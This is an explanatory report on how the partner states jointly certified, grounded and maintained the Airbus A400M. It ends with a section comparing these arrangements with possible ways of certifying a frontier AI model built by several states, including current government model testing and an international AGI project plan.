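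Fifteen working groups did the detailed review, in fields such as avionics, human factors and electronic warfare. AIN's *A400M Gets Military Ticket, but French Still Not Satisfied* (2013) describes them as multinational groups of officials supervised by the DGA, the technical lead for all seven governments.

The committee had close ties to the buyers. It was appointed by OCCAR, which managed the contract, and one of its members, the DGA, was both France's certifying authority and its purchasing agency. Britain had separated these roles in 2010 after the Nimrod inquiry. EASA had no stake in the purchase, which partly offset these ties, but it did not judge the military uses.

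### From the civil file to the military certificates

Slides on the committee's work from a MAWA Forum conference, published by the European Defence Agency (2016), outline the procedure:

1. The civil certification basis consisted of EASA's codes for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers, plus certification review items. A review item records how EASA and the applicant have settled a particular question, such as how a rule applies to a novel feature.
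2. The military airworthiness basis took over the whole civil basis and added military review items.
3. For qualification, the contract supplied a separate standard, the technical specification of the aircraft and two exhibits.
4. EASA's teams and the military teams divided the work under a letter of understanding.
5. The committee made a final assessment and recognised a "certificate of design".
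6. Each state issued its own military type certificate.

After that, each aircraft needed a national certificate of airworthiness, and OCCAR had to accept the type under the contract.

The side doors can illustrate the first three steps. A civil review covers the strength of a closed door. Military officials would also require that paratroopers can jump from the open door in flight without hitting the aircraft. The contract would then set how many paratroopers the aircraft has to drop in one pass.

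EASA's civil certification work had already dealt with some of the aircraft's military features. Its data sheet specifies side-wall seats for troops and seats for loadmasters, the crew members who look after the cargo, and approves the fuel system for several military fuels. The military teams could start from this work and concentrate on what changes when the seats are occupied.

The committee did not have to repeat EASA's review. A diagram in the European Defence Agency's *Military Airworthiness* shows that committee members could observe or witness the civil certification work and then recognise the result. Al Defaiya's *Airbus Military A400M Completes Critical Flight Test* (2012) reports that EASA and the committee were also examining the same test data, from reliability flights that Airbus Military finished on one test aircraft in December 2012.

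The partner states could share evidence more easily because they had kept to one type design for several missions, whereas the NH90 had 14 variants. But they did not promise to certify on identical terms. When EASA handed over the civil certificate, it said the national authorities would certify the military version under their "particular" requirements.

### The approvals of July 2013

Airbus Military had hoped to deliver the first production aircraft, MSN7, to France by June 2013. The aircraft flew over Paris in the Bastille Day parade on 14 July, but it did not yet have a military type certificate. The remaining approvals then came within about two weeks:

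| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | EASA | New edition of the civil data sheet, with all but one of the temporary deviations removed |
| 19 July | Partner states' committee | Approval of the common basis for military certification, on the committee's recommendation |
| 24 July | DGA | French military type certificate |
| By 1 August | OCCAR | Type acceptance on behalf of all seven states |

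Al Defaiya's *Airbus Military A400M Receives OCCAR Type Acceptance* (2013) gives the dates of the military steps, including a "common basis" on 19 July. This term seems to mean the shared technical conclusion on which each state could base its own certificate. It cannot mean a certification basis in the usual sense, because that comes before the tests.

The DGA issued the French certificate only five days later. It had led the technical review and chaired the committee, so it probably had little left to check. The other six states still had to make their own decisions.

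OCCAR's acceptance was contractual. After more than 5,000 hours of test flying, OCCAR accepted that the aircraft met the initial operating clearance, the first of the military standards that Airbus Military had to reach. The aircraft could therefore pass in 2013 without having every capability the states had ordered.

Even with the French certificate, the air force could not yet take MSN7. A DGA spokesman told AIN that OCCAR still had to decide that the type met the contract, and the DGA had to accept MSN7 itself. DGA specialists were already inspecting it at the factory in Seville. The spokesman described unfinished procedure and no dispute over safety, although AIN's headline suggests a dissatisfied customer. Airbus Military expected to deliver MSN7 within days of OCCAR accepting the type.

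### How Britain and Belgium used the common work

Britain brought the aircraft, which it calls the Atlas, into service in 2014, according to its purchasing organisation, DE&S. The committee's work did not exempt the aircraft from British rules. Key.Aero's *Next-generation airlift* lists meeting the Military Aviation Authority's safety regulations and engineering standards among the challenges of introducing it.

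Britain also fitted its own equipment. In September 2015, after the delivery of a seventh aircraft, the defence ministry said the programme had reached its contractual in-service milestone. Only four of the seven were then in daily service. The other three were having a defensive system specific to Britain installed and tested, according to 50 Sky Shades' *UK accepts seventh Airbus A400M* (2015). A common assessment can cover the shared aircraft, but Britain had to establish that its additions were safe.

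Belgium helped to certify the A400M before its airworthiness authority had a full legal basis. In 2016, Belgium listed the committee among its programme duties while the law defining the authority's powers was still a proposal. Bodet (2016), in *Implementing military airworthiness in a small country within an EU context*, expected the government to approve the law by the end of 2017, with a transition period until 2022. Belgium was then planning for seven A400Ms of its own and one for Luxembourg.

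The Belgian authority received no extra personnel and drew its specialists from the existing defence staff, so it could hardly have reviewed a new four-engine transport in 15 technical fields by itself. The committee gave it access to the work of larger authorities and a say in the recommendation. However, a small authority may lack the specialists to notice a mistake in a larger partner's analysis.

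The committee's work covered the design, so the states also had to organise maintenance and spare parts. Bodet lists a recognition project with the Spanish authority on using a Spanish document, PERAM 1, for the A400M's military parts. The European Defence Agency's *Conference Summary* credits civil-military cooperation for the initial certification, but treats the EMARs and mutual recognition as the key to efficient upkeep.

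### Paratroopers from both doors

The military certificates covered more capabilities as Airbus completed further tests. By late 2015 the company listed 14 certified capabilities, according to 50 Sky Shades' *Airbus proves more A400M capabilities, and eyes exports*. They included transporting heavy vehicles and helicopters, dropping cargo by gravity, and free-fall parachuting. Airbus had also demonstrated low-level flight in good visibility.

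Certifying the A400M to drop paratroopers from both side doors at once took much longer. Using both doors gets troops out faster, so they land closer together. But jumpers from opposite sides may collide in the disturbed air behind the aircraft, so engineers must show that the jumpers' paths stay far enough apart.

Airbus completed the certification flight test for simultaneous paratrooper dispatch in May 2020 with the DGA and the French and Belgian forces. The campaign involved more than 1,000 jumps. Shephard Media's *Airbus A400M achieves paratrooper simultaneous dispatch certification* reports that the engineers recorded the jumpers and modelled their trajectories in three dimensions. The resulting certification allows a maximum of 116 paratroopers, 58 from each door.

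If every one of 1,000 jumps went safely, the statistical bound applied earlier to the engine tests would show only that the risk of a serious collision is below about:

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% per jump.

With a full load of 116 jumpers, a risk of 0.3% per person would mean one collision in roughly every three drops, which no air force would accept. The modelling was therefore essential, because it could show how far apart the jumpers were even when none collided. The risk calculation assumes that the jumps are independent and equally risky, which would not be quite true in a real campaign.

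British paratroopers had to wait several more years for the defence ministry to clear the A400M for low-level parachuting. After trials in the United States in 2023, the Air and Space Warfare Centre held a capability demonstration over Salisbury Plain in March, apparently of 2024. The paratroopers jumped from both doors by day and night. The ministry announced the clearance on 14 April, according to Jennings's *UK continues to open up A400M tactical capabilities*.

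The 2020 certification established how many people could leave through the two doors, while the later British clearance covered low-level drops by the Royal Air Force. Britain ran its own trials before granting that clearance, even though Airbus had already completed the main campaign. The air force then had to train its instructors, aircrew and despatchers before the wider airborne force could use the aircraft.

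The gap reflects more than bureaucratic delay. Britain had until recently used the C-130J Hercules for such work, so it may have had less reason to hurry while that aircraft was available. Its forces also had to settle their own procedures and training, which a foreign certificate could not supply.

Qualification of automatic low-level flight was also split into stages. The system flies the aircraft close to the ground, where hills can hide it from radar. The first qualification, in May 2020, covered flight when the crew could see outside, according to Airforce Technology. A second phase was to cover flight on instruments when they could not. The difference matters for safety because a crew in cloud cannot see a ridge and correct the system's error, so they have to trust the system.

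### Keeping seven certificates up to date

The A400M programme committee, through which the partner states oversee the project, kept the CQC running after the first approvals and obtained EASA's continued support. The European Defence Agency's conference slides list an agreed procedure for identifying and reporting incidents and extensive reuse of the manufacturer's civil processes. Since 31 July 2014, Airbus Defence and Space's design organisation has carried out the civil certificate holder's duties with EASA's approval.

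EASA still analyses faults and drafts airworthiness directives, which bind the operators of civil aircraft. No A400M is in civil service, so EASA sends the directives to the manufacturer and the military authorities instead of publishing them. EASA's *Explanatory Statement for Absence of AD document* (2017) calls the content a "recommendation" and names the CQC as the authorities' representative. The military authority of the state where the aircraft is registered issues the legally valid order. EASA's *Explanatory Statement for Absence of AD document* (2016) applies the same rule to the engine.

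A crack in a Malaysian aircraft's engine led to one such directive. EASA called for inspections of all similar engines, a follow-up after 500 hours, and further checks every 250 hours. The German air force found minor cracks in its 10 affected engines. Its spokesman said such cracks were common in combustion chambers and did not affect safety (The Star, *Airbus says no more cracks found in A400M engines*, 2017). The warning reached several fleets, but each authority was responsible for deciding what to require for its own aircraft.

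The arrangement was still in use in 2026. EASA's *Explanatory Statement for Absence of AD document* (2026) repeats that there is no civil A400M and that the national order is the binding one. It no longer names the CQC as the authorities' representative, but the committee may still have that role. EASA's *2021-0077R1* (2025), a revised directive for the aircraft, refers technical questions to Airbus and questions about the recommendation to the responsible military authority.

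### Export customers in 2026

Airforce Technology's *Airbus allude to uncertainties in future orders of A400M* reports that Airbus had delivered 137 of the 178 A400Ms on order by the time it published its 2025 results. The export customers, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, are not among the seven nations, so they have no representatives on the committee.

Malaysia was the first customer outside the partner states to receive an A400M. Its chief of defence forces accepted the first of four at Seville on 9 March 2015, according to AviTrader's *Malaysia takes delivery of first Airbus A400M* (2015). The article does not name a certifying authority, so the handover does not show how much of the certification evidence Malaysia examined itself.

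An export customer could examine the evidence itself, or it could rely on a partner state's certificate and check only its own equipment and uses. Relying on the certificate is cheaper, but it requires continued access to the design data and to warnings about faults. EASA's rule on directives also applies to export customers. An aircraft on the Malaysian register is therefore bound by Malaysia's directives, even though Malaysia had no part in the committee that certified the common design.

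### What the committee saved

If seven authorities had each reviewed the 15 technical fields separately, they would have carried out:

7 × 15 = 105 national reviews.

The committee needed only 15 joint specialist groups, where separate national certifications might have required 105 teams. The governments did not necessarily save six-sevenths of the work, because 15 groups with one specialist from every state would still have needed 105 specialists. In that case, the saving would have gone mainly to Airbus, which had to explain its evidence to 15 groups instead of 105 teams. The governments saved more wherever a state left a field to its partners.

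No partner has published a comparison with what separate certification would have cost, and the European Defence Agency's estimate for common procedures does not measure what the committee saved. The agency's brochure presents the A400M as current practice. For future aircraft, it proposes a simpler route in which the partner authorities would all work under the EMARs and involve EASA only "if appropriate".

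A single certifying body would have reduced the number of reviewers further. INTA has that role under the A330 tanker contract, and the airworthiness authorities then endorse its certifications (Airbus, 2020). But the A400M, unlike the tanker, was a new design that seven governments had paid to develop, so they had more reason to want their own officials in the review.

EASA has since made written agreements with individual military authorities for helicopters. According to EASA, its arrangement with the German authority for the H145 sets out each side's responsibilities from design through to operation and draws on lessons from earlier civil-military projects. EASA's *A new step in a long lasting and fruitful cooperation* describes a similar arrangement with the DGA for the H160M. Both arrangements divide the work between civil and military officials, but neither involves reconciling the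 needs of seven military customers.

### When one state disagrees

The committee only recommended military certification, so a state that doubted the evidence could withhold its own certificate or attach limits to it, and the other six could still certify the aircraft. Neither Theatrum Belli nor Thomas's *A400M recommended for military certification* gives a voting rule for the recommendation, so it is unclear whether one representative could have blocked it.

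The contract gave a dissenting state more power over its partners. OCCAR needed every partner country's consent to declare the aircraft qualified, according to Theatrum Belli, and France could not take delivery until OCCAR had done so. A state that thought the aircraft fell short of the contract could therefore have held up the French delivery, even after the DGA had certified it as safe. The accounts of July 2013 report no such objection, so they do not show how the partners would have resolved one.

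A dispute over a later capability would be easier to contain if a state could leave it unused. If Germany accepted automatic low-level flight in clear weather but doubted the evidence for flight in cloud, it could restrict its own crews to clear weather while France used the full capability. The German aircraft would be less useful on a joint mission, but France would not have to wait.

The dispute would be harder to contain if Germany wanted a change to the flight-control software. The other states would have to accept the new version, along with the testing it required, or let Germany operate a different one. Separate versions would let each state decide for itself, but evidence from one fleet would no longer apply automatically to the others, and the partners would lose part of the benefit of certifying a single design.

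## How partner states grounded the A400M and returned it to flight

On 9 May 2015, an A400M on its first flight crashed near Seville after three of its four engines stopped responding to the pilots because their control computers had lost stored data. The aircraft, MSN23, was due for delivery to Turkey the following month. Four of the six Airbus employees on board died. Five air forces were then flying 12 other A400Ms, and no joint body could ground them all. The partner states' certification committee could only make recommendations, and Malaysia, one of the five operators, had no seat on it. Each government therefore had to decide for itself whether to ground its aircraft, before anyone knew the cause.

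### The groundings

| State | Aircraft in service | Decision after the crash | Return to flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2 | 9 May: paused all flights | 16 June |
| Germany | 1 | 9 May: suspended flights | 14 July |
| Turkey | 2 | 10 May: suspended flights | 17 June |
| Malaysia | 1 | By 11 May: grounded its aircraft | Date unclear |
| France | 6 | 10 May: allowed only priority flights | Never fully grounded |
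| Spain | None | 11 May: withdrew permission for test flights of newly built aircraft | 18 June |

Britain was the first to ground its A400Ms after the crash in Spain, and Germany followed the same day, according to DW's *Airbus plane crashes in Spain*. Turkey also grounded its aircraft, according to AFP's *Britain, Germany and Turkey ground A400 military planes* (2015), as did Malaysia, according to The Express Tribune's *Malaysia grounds Airbus A400M after Spain crash* (2015).

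The French military first insisted that it had no reason to ground its fleet, DW reported. France then limited the aircraft to priority flights in operations already under way (NZ Herald, 2015). It owned half of the A400Ms in service, so it had more to lose from a grounding than the other operators did. Germany's only aircraft was still in a test phase. A German defence ministry spokesman quoted by the Macau Daily Times said that it had shown a "large number of shortcomings", though none that made it unfit to fly.

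Spain had no A400M in service, but Airbus assembles the aircraft in Seville and needed Spanish permission to fly each new one before delivery. On 10 May the Spanish defence minister, Pedro Morenes, urged other countries not to draw "hasty conclusions". Spain suspended production test flights the next day, and INTA, the Spanish aerospace institute, withdrew the permits. The minister explained that new aircraft should not fly until investigators knew what had happened (Giles, 2015, *Spain halts Airbus A400M test flights pending crash cause*).

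The Spanish decision also affected other states' fleets. By mid-June, FlightGlobal counted six finished aircraft that could not leave the factory, five for Britain and one for France.

### Conflicting accounts of the prototypes

Airbus also used three development A400Ms to test new capabilities, and reports differ on whether Spain grounded these too. DefenceTalk's *Spain allows A400M test flights to resume after deadly crash* reports that on 11 June, after a meeting between Airbus and INTA, the Spanish defence ministry announced that prototypes could resume test flights but aircraft still in production could not. Airforce Technology's *Spain's INTA releases airworthiness certificates of Airbus A-400M prototypes* likewise reports that INTA had suspended the prototypes' certificates after the accident.

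Airbus contradicted this account in a statement reproduced in EDR Magazine's *Airbus Defence and Space set to resume A400M deliveries* (2015), saying that the restrictions had not affected its three development aircraft.

The flight record supports Airbus's account. One of the three development aircraft, MSN4, flew from Toulouse to Seville on 12 May, the day after Spain's suspension, with the head of Airbus's military aircraft business on board as a flight engineer. At the time, FlightGlobal quoted Airbus as saying that the Spanish authorities had suspended only flights of "production aircraft that are in preparation for delivery". By the Paris air show in June, the development aircraft had been flying daily.

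The prototypes therefore kept flying, but it is less clear what the ministry allowed on 11 June. It may have restored Spanish documents for particular test flights. Defense News' *Airbus Still Waiting for Spain A400M Test Flights To Resume* (2015) reports that the ministry lifted some restrictions on three aircraft, the same number as in the development fleet. An Airbus spokesman said the next day that people had misread the ministry's statement and that newly assembled aircraft remained grounded.

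### Who controlled the evidence

The Spanish government first gave the investigation to a team of civilian experts from its transport and defence ministries. The team withdrew within days because it was unfamiliar with the aircraft's military configuration, according to Defense News' *Spanish Air Force Takes Over Airbus A400M Crash Probe* (2015). CITAAM, Spain's military air accident investigation agency, took over. The fault turned out to involve engine computers that EASA had certified under civil rules.

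Searchers recovered the two flight recorders on 10 May and delivered them to a judge in Seville, the Macau Daily Times reported. The judge ordered the investigation to be kept secret. Spain then passed the recorders to the French military accident bureau, BEAD, which at first could not read them because they were incompatible with the French armaments directorate's equipment. Wall (2015) reports in *Airbus CEO Says A400M Black Box Data Recovered* that one recorder had to go to its manufacturer in the United States.

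In DefenceTalk's *A400M accident update number 2*, Airbus described its own part as a "support role". On 27 May its chief executive, Tom Enders, complained to shareholders that the data had been available for more than a week but Spain had not shared them. Two days later the company had the first results. Its chief of strategy, Marwan Lahoud, told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the recorders showed no structural fault but confirmed a serious quality problem in final assembly, according to IndustryWeek's *Airbus Admits 'Assembly Quality Problem' after A400M Crash* (2015).

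The air forces received a formal notice only on the evening of 2 June. Defence Turkey's *Statement Regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M Operators* (2015) gives the notice's preliminary analysis, which CITAAM made with technical advice from Airbus. Power on engines 1, 2 and 3 had frozen after lift-off, while engine 4 responded normally. When the pilots moved the levers to idle, those three engines reduced power and then stayed at idle.

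Operators therefore waited 24 days for the first findings from the recorders, including about two weeks after technicians had extracted the data. Meanwhile, they had to keep their aircraft grounded or rely on Airbus's own theory of the crash. NDTV reported that just after the accident, a German military spokesman told AFP that Germany was awaiting results from Airbus, but Airbus did not have the recorder data either.

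The secrecy did less harm than it might have because Airbus identified the likely fault from its own analysis and warned operators on 19 May. If Airbus had been wrong, air forces would have spent two weeks checking the wrong equipment while the evidence that could have revealed the mistake stayed in Spain.

There were still good reasons to limit access. Airbus had built the aircraft and employed its crew, including the two survivors, so it had an interest in how investigators explained the crash. Early access to the recordings could have helped the company prepare its own account before witnesses had given theirs. Morenes had said that investigators would consider human as well as technical factors, so confidentiality also protected the dead pilots from public judgement based on partial evidence.

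These reasons justify keeping the cockpit voice recording and witness evidence confidential. They are much weaker reasons for withholding engine data from other states' military authorities, which had to decide whether their own crews could fly. As soon as investigators could read the data, they could have sent those authorities a short technical notice in confidence.

### How a warning becomes an order

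A manufacturer is usually the first to tell operators about a fault, but it cannot force them to act. EASA explains in its answers to workshop participants that a manufacturer's service bulletin is not legally binding, even when it sets a deadline. A directive is binding, but for the A400M it must come from the national military authority, because EASA can only make recommendations.

In its alert of 19 May 2015, Airbus asked every operator to check the engines' electronic control units once, and to make further checks after replacing an engine or a control unit, because this work could introduce the fault into an aircraft that had already passed.

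National authorities then decided how far to rely on the alert. Spain's armaments directorate lifted its restrictions on 18 June, but only for aircraft that had passed the checks in the alert. Britain went further. According to FlightGlobal, the Royal Air Force said it had checked both the aircraft and how it operated them, and had added procedures. The German air force planned to resume flying after its own software checks.

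Britain's written procedure for handling such warnings is *RA5805 Issue 7*. The project team sends the required work to mechanics as a technical instruction or a modification leaflet. The type airworthiness authority can defer or reject a directive or bulletin about an unsafe condition. That official should then seek approval from a senior director in the defence ministry's purchasing organisation, or from the aircraft's sponsor, and make sure the duty holder knows and can consider the risk to life. The procedure makes a refusal visible, although the approval may come from the organisation that bought the aircraft.

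National orders can also stay in force after the advice behind them is withdrawn. On 29 July 2025 EASA cancelled a directive for the A400M's engine that it had issued six weeks earlier (*2025-0132-CN*, 2025). Any military authority that had already turned the directive into an order would have to withdraw that order itself.

### The gearbox fault of 2016

The next serious fault developed more slowly, and air forces could manage it while they kept flying. Each A400M engine drives its propeller through a gearbox made by Avio Aero of Italy. In early 2016 this gearbox had several defects. According to AirInsight, one was a ring gear weakened by a heat-treatment error. The most persistent was cracking in the input pinion plug. *A400M oppdatering* (2016) explains that the cracks could release metal particles into the oil, where a magnetic detector would pick them up.

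The cracking occurred only in engines whose propellers turn clockwise, two of the four on each aircraft. Defence Blog's *Airbus has confirmed problems with engine of the A400M military transport aircraft* counts 48 such engines on the 24 aircraft delivered by then, and reports that a gearbox on a new British aircraft had already shed metal.

EASA issued a directive that called for immediate inspection of the engines on the wing and replacement of any that showed damage. In late April FlightGlobal could report that the directive existed but had no details of it. Avio Aero's recommended schedule appears in AIN's *Progress Reported On Latest A400M Problems* (2016): a first inspection after 200 flying hours and another every 20 hours after that. By 640 hours, an engine on this schedule would have needed:

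(640 − 200) ÷ 20 + 1 = 23 inspections.

Each aircraft has two such engines, making 46 engine inspections. Airbus therefore began testing an interim repair on one of its development aircraft. By late June the two modified engines had each run for 100 hours, and Airbus hoped for certification by September and an inspection interval of 600 hours.

EASA certified the repair in July. The first inspection would now come at 650 hours, according to DefenseMirror's *EASA Certifies Interim Fix For A400M Transport Aircraft Engine Power Gearbox Issue* (2016). A permanent solution was not expected before the end of 2017.

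Until the repair was ready, the authorities and air forces had to apply the inspections to their own fleets:

- Germany found cracks on two of its three aircraft, and Airbus prepared to replace an engine on one of them, according to Defence Blog's *Two out of three German A400Ms have cracks in their propeller gearboxes*.
- France continued to accept deliveries. In June it took MSN33, the first A400M able to fly tactical missions.
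- Operators in general had to follow restrictions on how they used the aircraft, as Hoyle (2016), in *FARNBOROUGH*, reported shortly before EASA certified the repair.

This response was more measured than the groundings of 2015, which was justified because inspectors could look for cracks and metal in the oil could warn them of damage. At Seville the engines stopped responding after lift-off, when the crew could no longer stay on the ground, so operators could ensure safety only by grounding their aircraft until they knew what to check.

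### Germany's refusal of two aircraft

Germany used a different power in November 2019, when its air force, which already had 31 A400Ms, refused to accept two more because of technical problems. Meyer (2019), in *Airbus's A400M Was Meant to Be the Pride of Europe's Military*, reports that workers had not tightened some propeller bolts enough, so the bolts could come loose in rare, violent manoeuvres. Loose bolts could damage the structure, but the propeller would not fall off. An air force spokesperson said the repair would take a day per aircraft.

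The problem had first appeared on a French A400M, and Airbus then advised all its customers to inspect theirs. The company said the fault was not critical for safety and that customers were still accepting and flying the aircraft. Germany had therefore decided differently from other customers about the same problem.

Mal Craghill, a former commander of Britain's Air Warfare School, suspected that Germany wanted to press Airbus to repair the engines faster. He pointed out that Germany had few major operations at the time, so it could wait for the aircraft. His explanation is plausible because refusing delivery puts commercial pressure on the manufacturer but does not make aircraft already in service safer. If the German authority had thought the bolts dangerous, the obvious step would have been to restrict or ground the fleet, so the refusal is better evidence of Germany's power as a buyer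 than of independent safety judgement.

### Independent judgement or delay

The benefit of separate national authority was clearest on the first day, when Britain and Germany could stop flying within hours even though France wanted to continue. If all the operators had needed to agree, France could have delayed the groundings. A single authority with binding powers could also have acted quickly, but it would have had to set one acceptable level of risk for both a French fleet on operations and a German aircraft still in testing.

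The decisions to return to flight look much less independent. Britain, Turkey and Spain lifted their pauses on three successive days, Britain after 38 days. Their authorities all had the alert of 19 May and the findings of 2 June, so the close timing probably reflects shared information, and perhaps some coordination, more than separate technical conclusions.

A second examination makes an aircraft safer only if it can reveal something the first one missed. The British checks could have done this, because they covered both the engine computers and how the air force operated the aircraft. Germany took four weeks longer than Britain to resume flights. When its aircraft flew again, the pilot said that the air force had ruled out the problems behind the crash. Neither country announced that its checks had found a new fault. The extra German time therefore has no known safety benefit, though it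 did little harm because it kept only one aircraft grounded.

Spain had the best reason to stop flights, because the aircraft that crashed had just left the same assembly line as the ones it grounded. Its delay was also the most disruptive. The ban lasted 30 days after Airbus had told operators what to check, and 16 days after the recorder findings supported that advice. INTA used part of this time to ask Airbus for more information. Earlier access to the recorder data might have let it decide sooner.

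The delay did little lasting harm to the customers. France received its waiting aircraft on 19 June, and on 5 July Britain received its first since the crash, according to Defense Daily's *Third A400M Atlas Delivered to UK, First Since Crash*. DefenceTalk (2015) reported that the British defence ministry did not expect the pause to have affected the A400M's in-service date. Airbus bore the more immediate cost, because customers made no payments while it could not deliver their aircraft.

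## Who could certify a jointly built AI model

If several states paid for and built one frontier AI model, each would have to decide whether the model was safe to use on its territory. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, and it could do serious public harm if it malfunctioned or someone misused it. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

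Suppose that Britain, Italy and Japan, already partners in the GCAP fighter, build such a model and run it from a data centre in Britain. British testers find it acceptable, but Italian testers think it would help a criminal break into hospital networks, so Italy bars it. The ban resembles Germany's grounding of its A400M in 2015, but gives Italy less protection. Germany removed the danger to its crew by keeping the aircraft on the ground, whereas a criminal abroad could still use the model to attack an Italian hospital.

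### Safety approval in the proposals for joint projects

Researchers have published several plans for joint AI projects, many of them called "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory that states fund together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three meanings of the label: shared computers for any large AI research project, a joint effort to train frontier models, and a laboratory for safety research. Only a project that trains frontier models would produce something to certify. The paper suggests that one joint project could be easier to keep safe and secure than many separate ones, if each additional developer adds large risks.

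The most centralised plan is the Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC). *Taking control* (2023) describes it as the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe and beneficial, so approval would come before development. The plan does not specify how many leaders must agree or whether the experts could overrule them.

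*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies, and rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. The partnership would exist alongside domestic regulation and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, so the builder would have outside regulators.

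Security concerns could instead lead governments to run the project themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. A government that took over development would be judging its own product.

The research organisation Forethought has published a more detailed plan, including a draft treaty. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents the plan as tentative work in progress. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for this precedent over CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI would probably have mainly commercial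 uses.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract development to one or more companies. Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

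The draft treaty omits the second condition, and this could remove the partners' control over deployment. Countries would have votes but companies that bought shares would not. If only the founders held voting shares at first, the American share of the vote would be:

52 ÷ (52 + 15) = 78%.

A further 10% of the shares is reserved for countries that follow the project's rules. Even if all of these carried votes, the American share would be 52 ÷ 77, or about 68%, still more than two thirds. Until other countries bought shares, the United States could approve deployment by itself. With the second condition, it would need five partners.

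The draft treaty requires extensive testing to reduce the risk that people lose control of the system, but it does not name a body to do it. It also has no step at which each member approves the model for its own territory. Instead, investors, who would share the profits, vote on approval. Forethought limits the partners' influence to a few decisions so that the plan is acceptable to Washington and bureaucracy does not stall it.

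Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed it, engineers would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project, but a partner could also use a kill switch if it thought the model had become dangerous.

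### Who tests AI models in late 2026

Testing, auditing and permission to release are easy to confuse. Testing means running a model and measuring what it can do. Auditing means checking whether a developer has followed the rules and procedures it claims to follow, sometimes without examining the model itself. Permission to release is a legal decision that a model may go into use. In aviation, the equivalents are test flights, approvals of design organisations and type certificates, and one authority can oversee all three. Governments have built up much more capacity to test AI models than power to stop their release.

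Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and does research on them. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) states that the institute wants to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Its access to models also depends on the companies. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

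The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. With earlier agreements covering Anthropic and OpenAI, the total came to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, and some testing could take place in classified settings. Any improvements developers made as a result were voluntary.

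An executive order of June 2026 added a second voluntary channel. The order required the Treasury and two security agencies to write classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers may choose to give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If it stays secret, a partner state cannot judge whether the American tests would satisfy its own requirements.

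The order rules out using the framework for compulsory licensing, but a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that release would generally depend on following its recommendations. This would be close to requiring the government's permission, except that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, whereas a new type of aircraft cannot enter service just because the authority is late.

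The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission can stop a model but does not certify it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Act excludes systems marketed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that other jurisdictions have similar exclusions. Three states that built a model only for their armed forces could therefore avoid the main civilian rules.

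Cross-border testing has mostly been joint research. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the report on that test. A wider network of government institutes, founded in November 2024, has also run joint exercises, but it has no authority to approve or block a model.

Auditors have a smaller role so far. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies signed commitments at the White House that cover internal evaluations, independent external audits and board oversight. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the commitments as voluntary. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors. An auditor could check a company's conduct against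 what it publishes, but the audit report would not give anyone permission to release a model.

### Four arrangements for a model built by three states

The aircraft programmes described earlier divide certification work in four different ways. The table applies each to the imagined British, Italian and Japanese model. It is an extrapolation from aircraft practice and does not describe any existing AI scheme.

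| Arrangement | Who sees the weights and classified evidence | Who signs | Who can refuse | Who can order withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national certification | All three authorities can examine the weights; each keeps its own classified tests | Each state | Each state, for its own territory | Each state at home; only Britain can order the data centre to stop |
| Joint assessment with national certificates | A joint team at one secure site; each state runs its most secret tests alone and shares the result | Each state, after a joint recommendation | Each state, for its own territory | Each state at home, unless the treaty creates a common power to stop the model |
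| Lead state | The lead authority; partners receive a summary | The lead state | Partners can only decline to use the model | The lead state, if the treaty gives it power over the data centre |
| Supranational certifier | The certifier's staff, with security clearance from all three states | The certifier | No single state, except over military use | The certifier, with binding effect in all three states |

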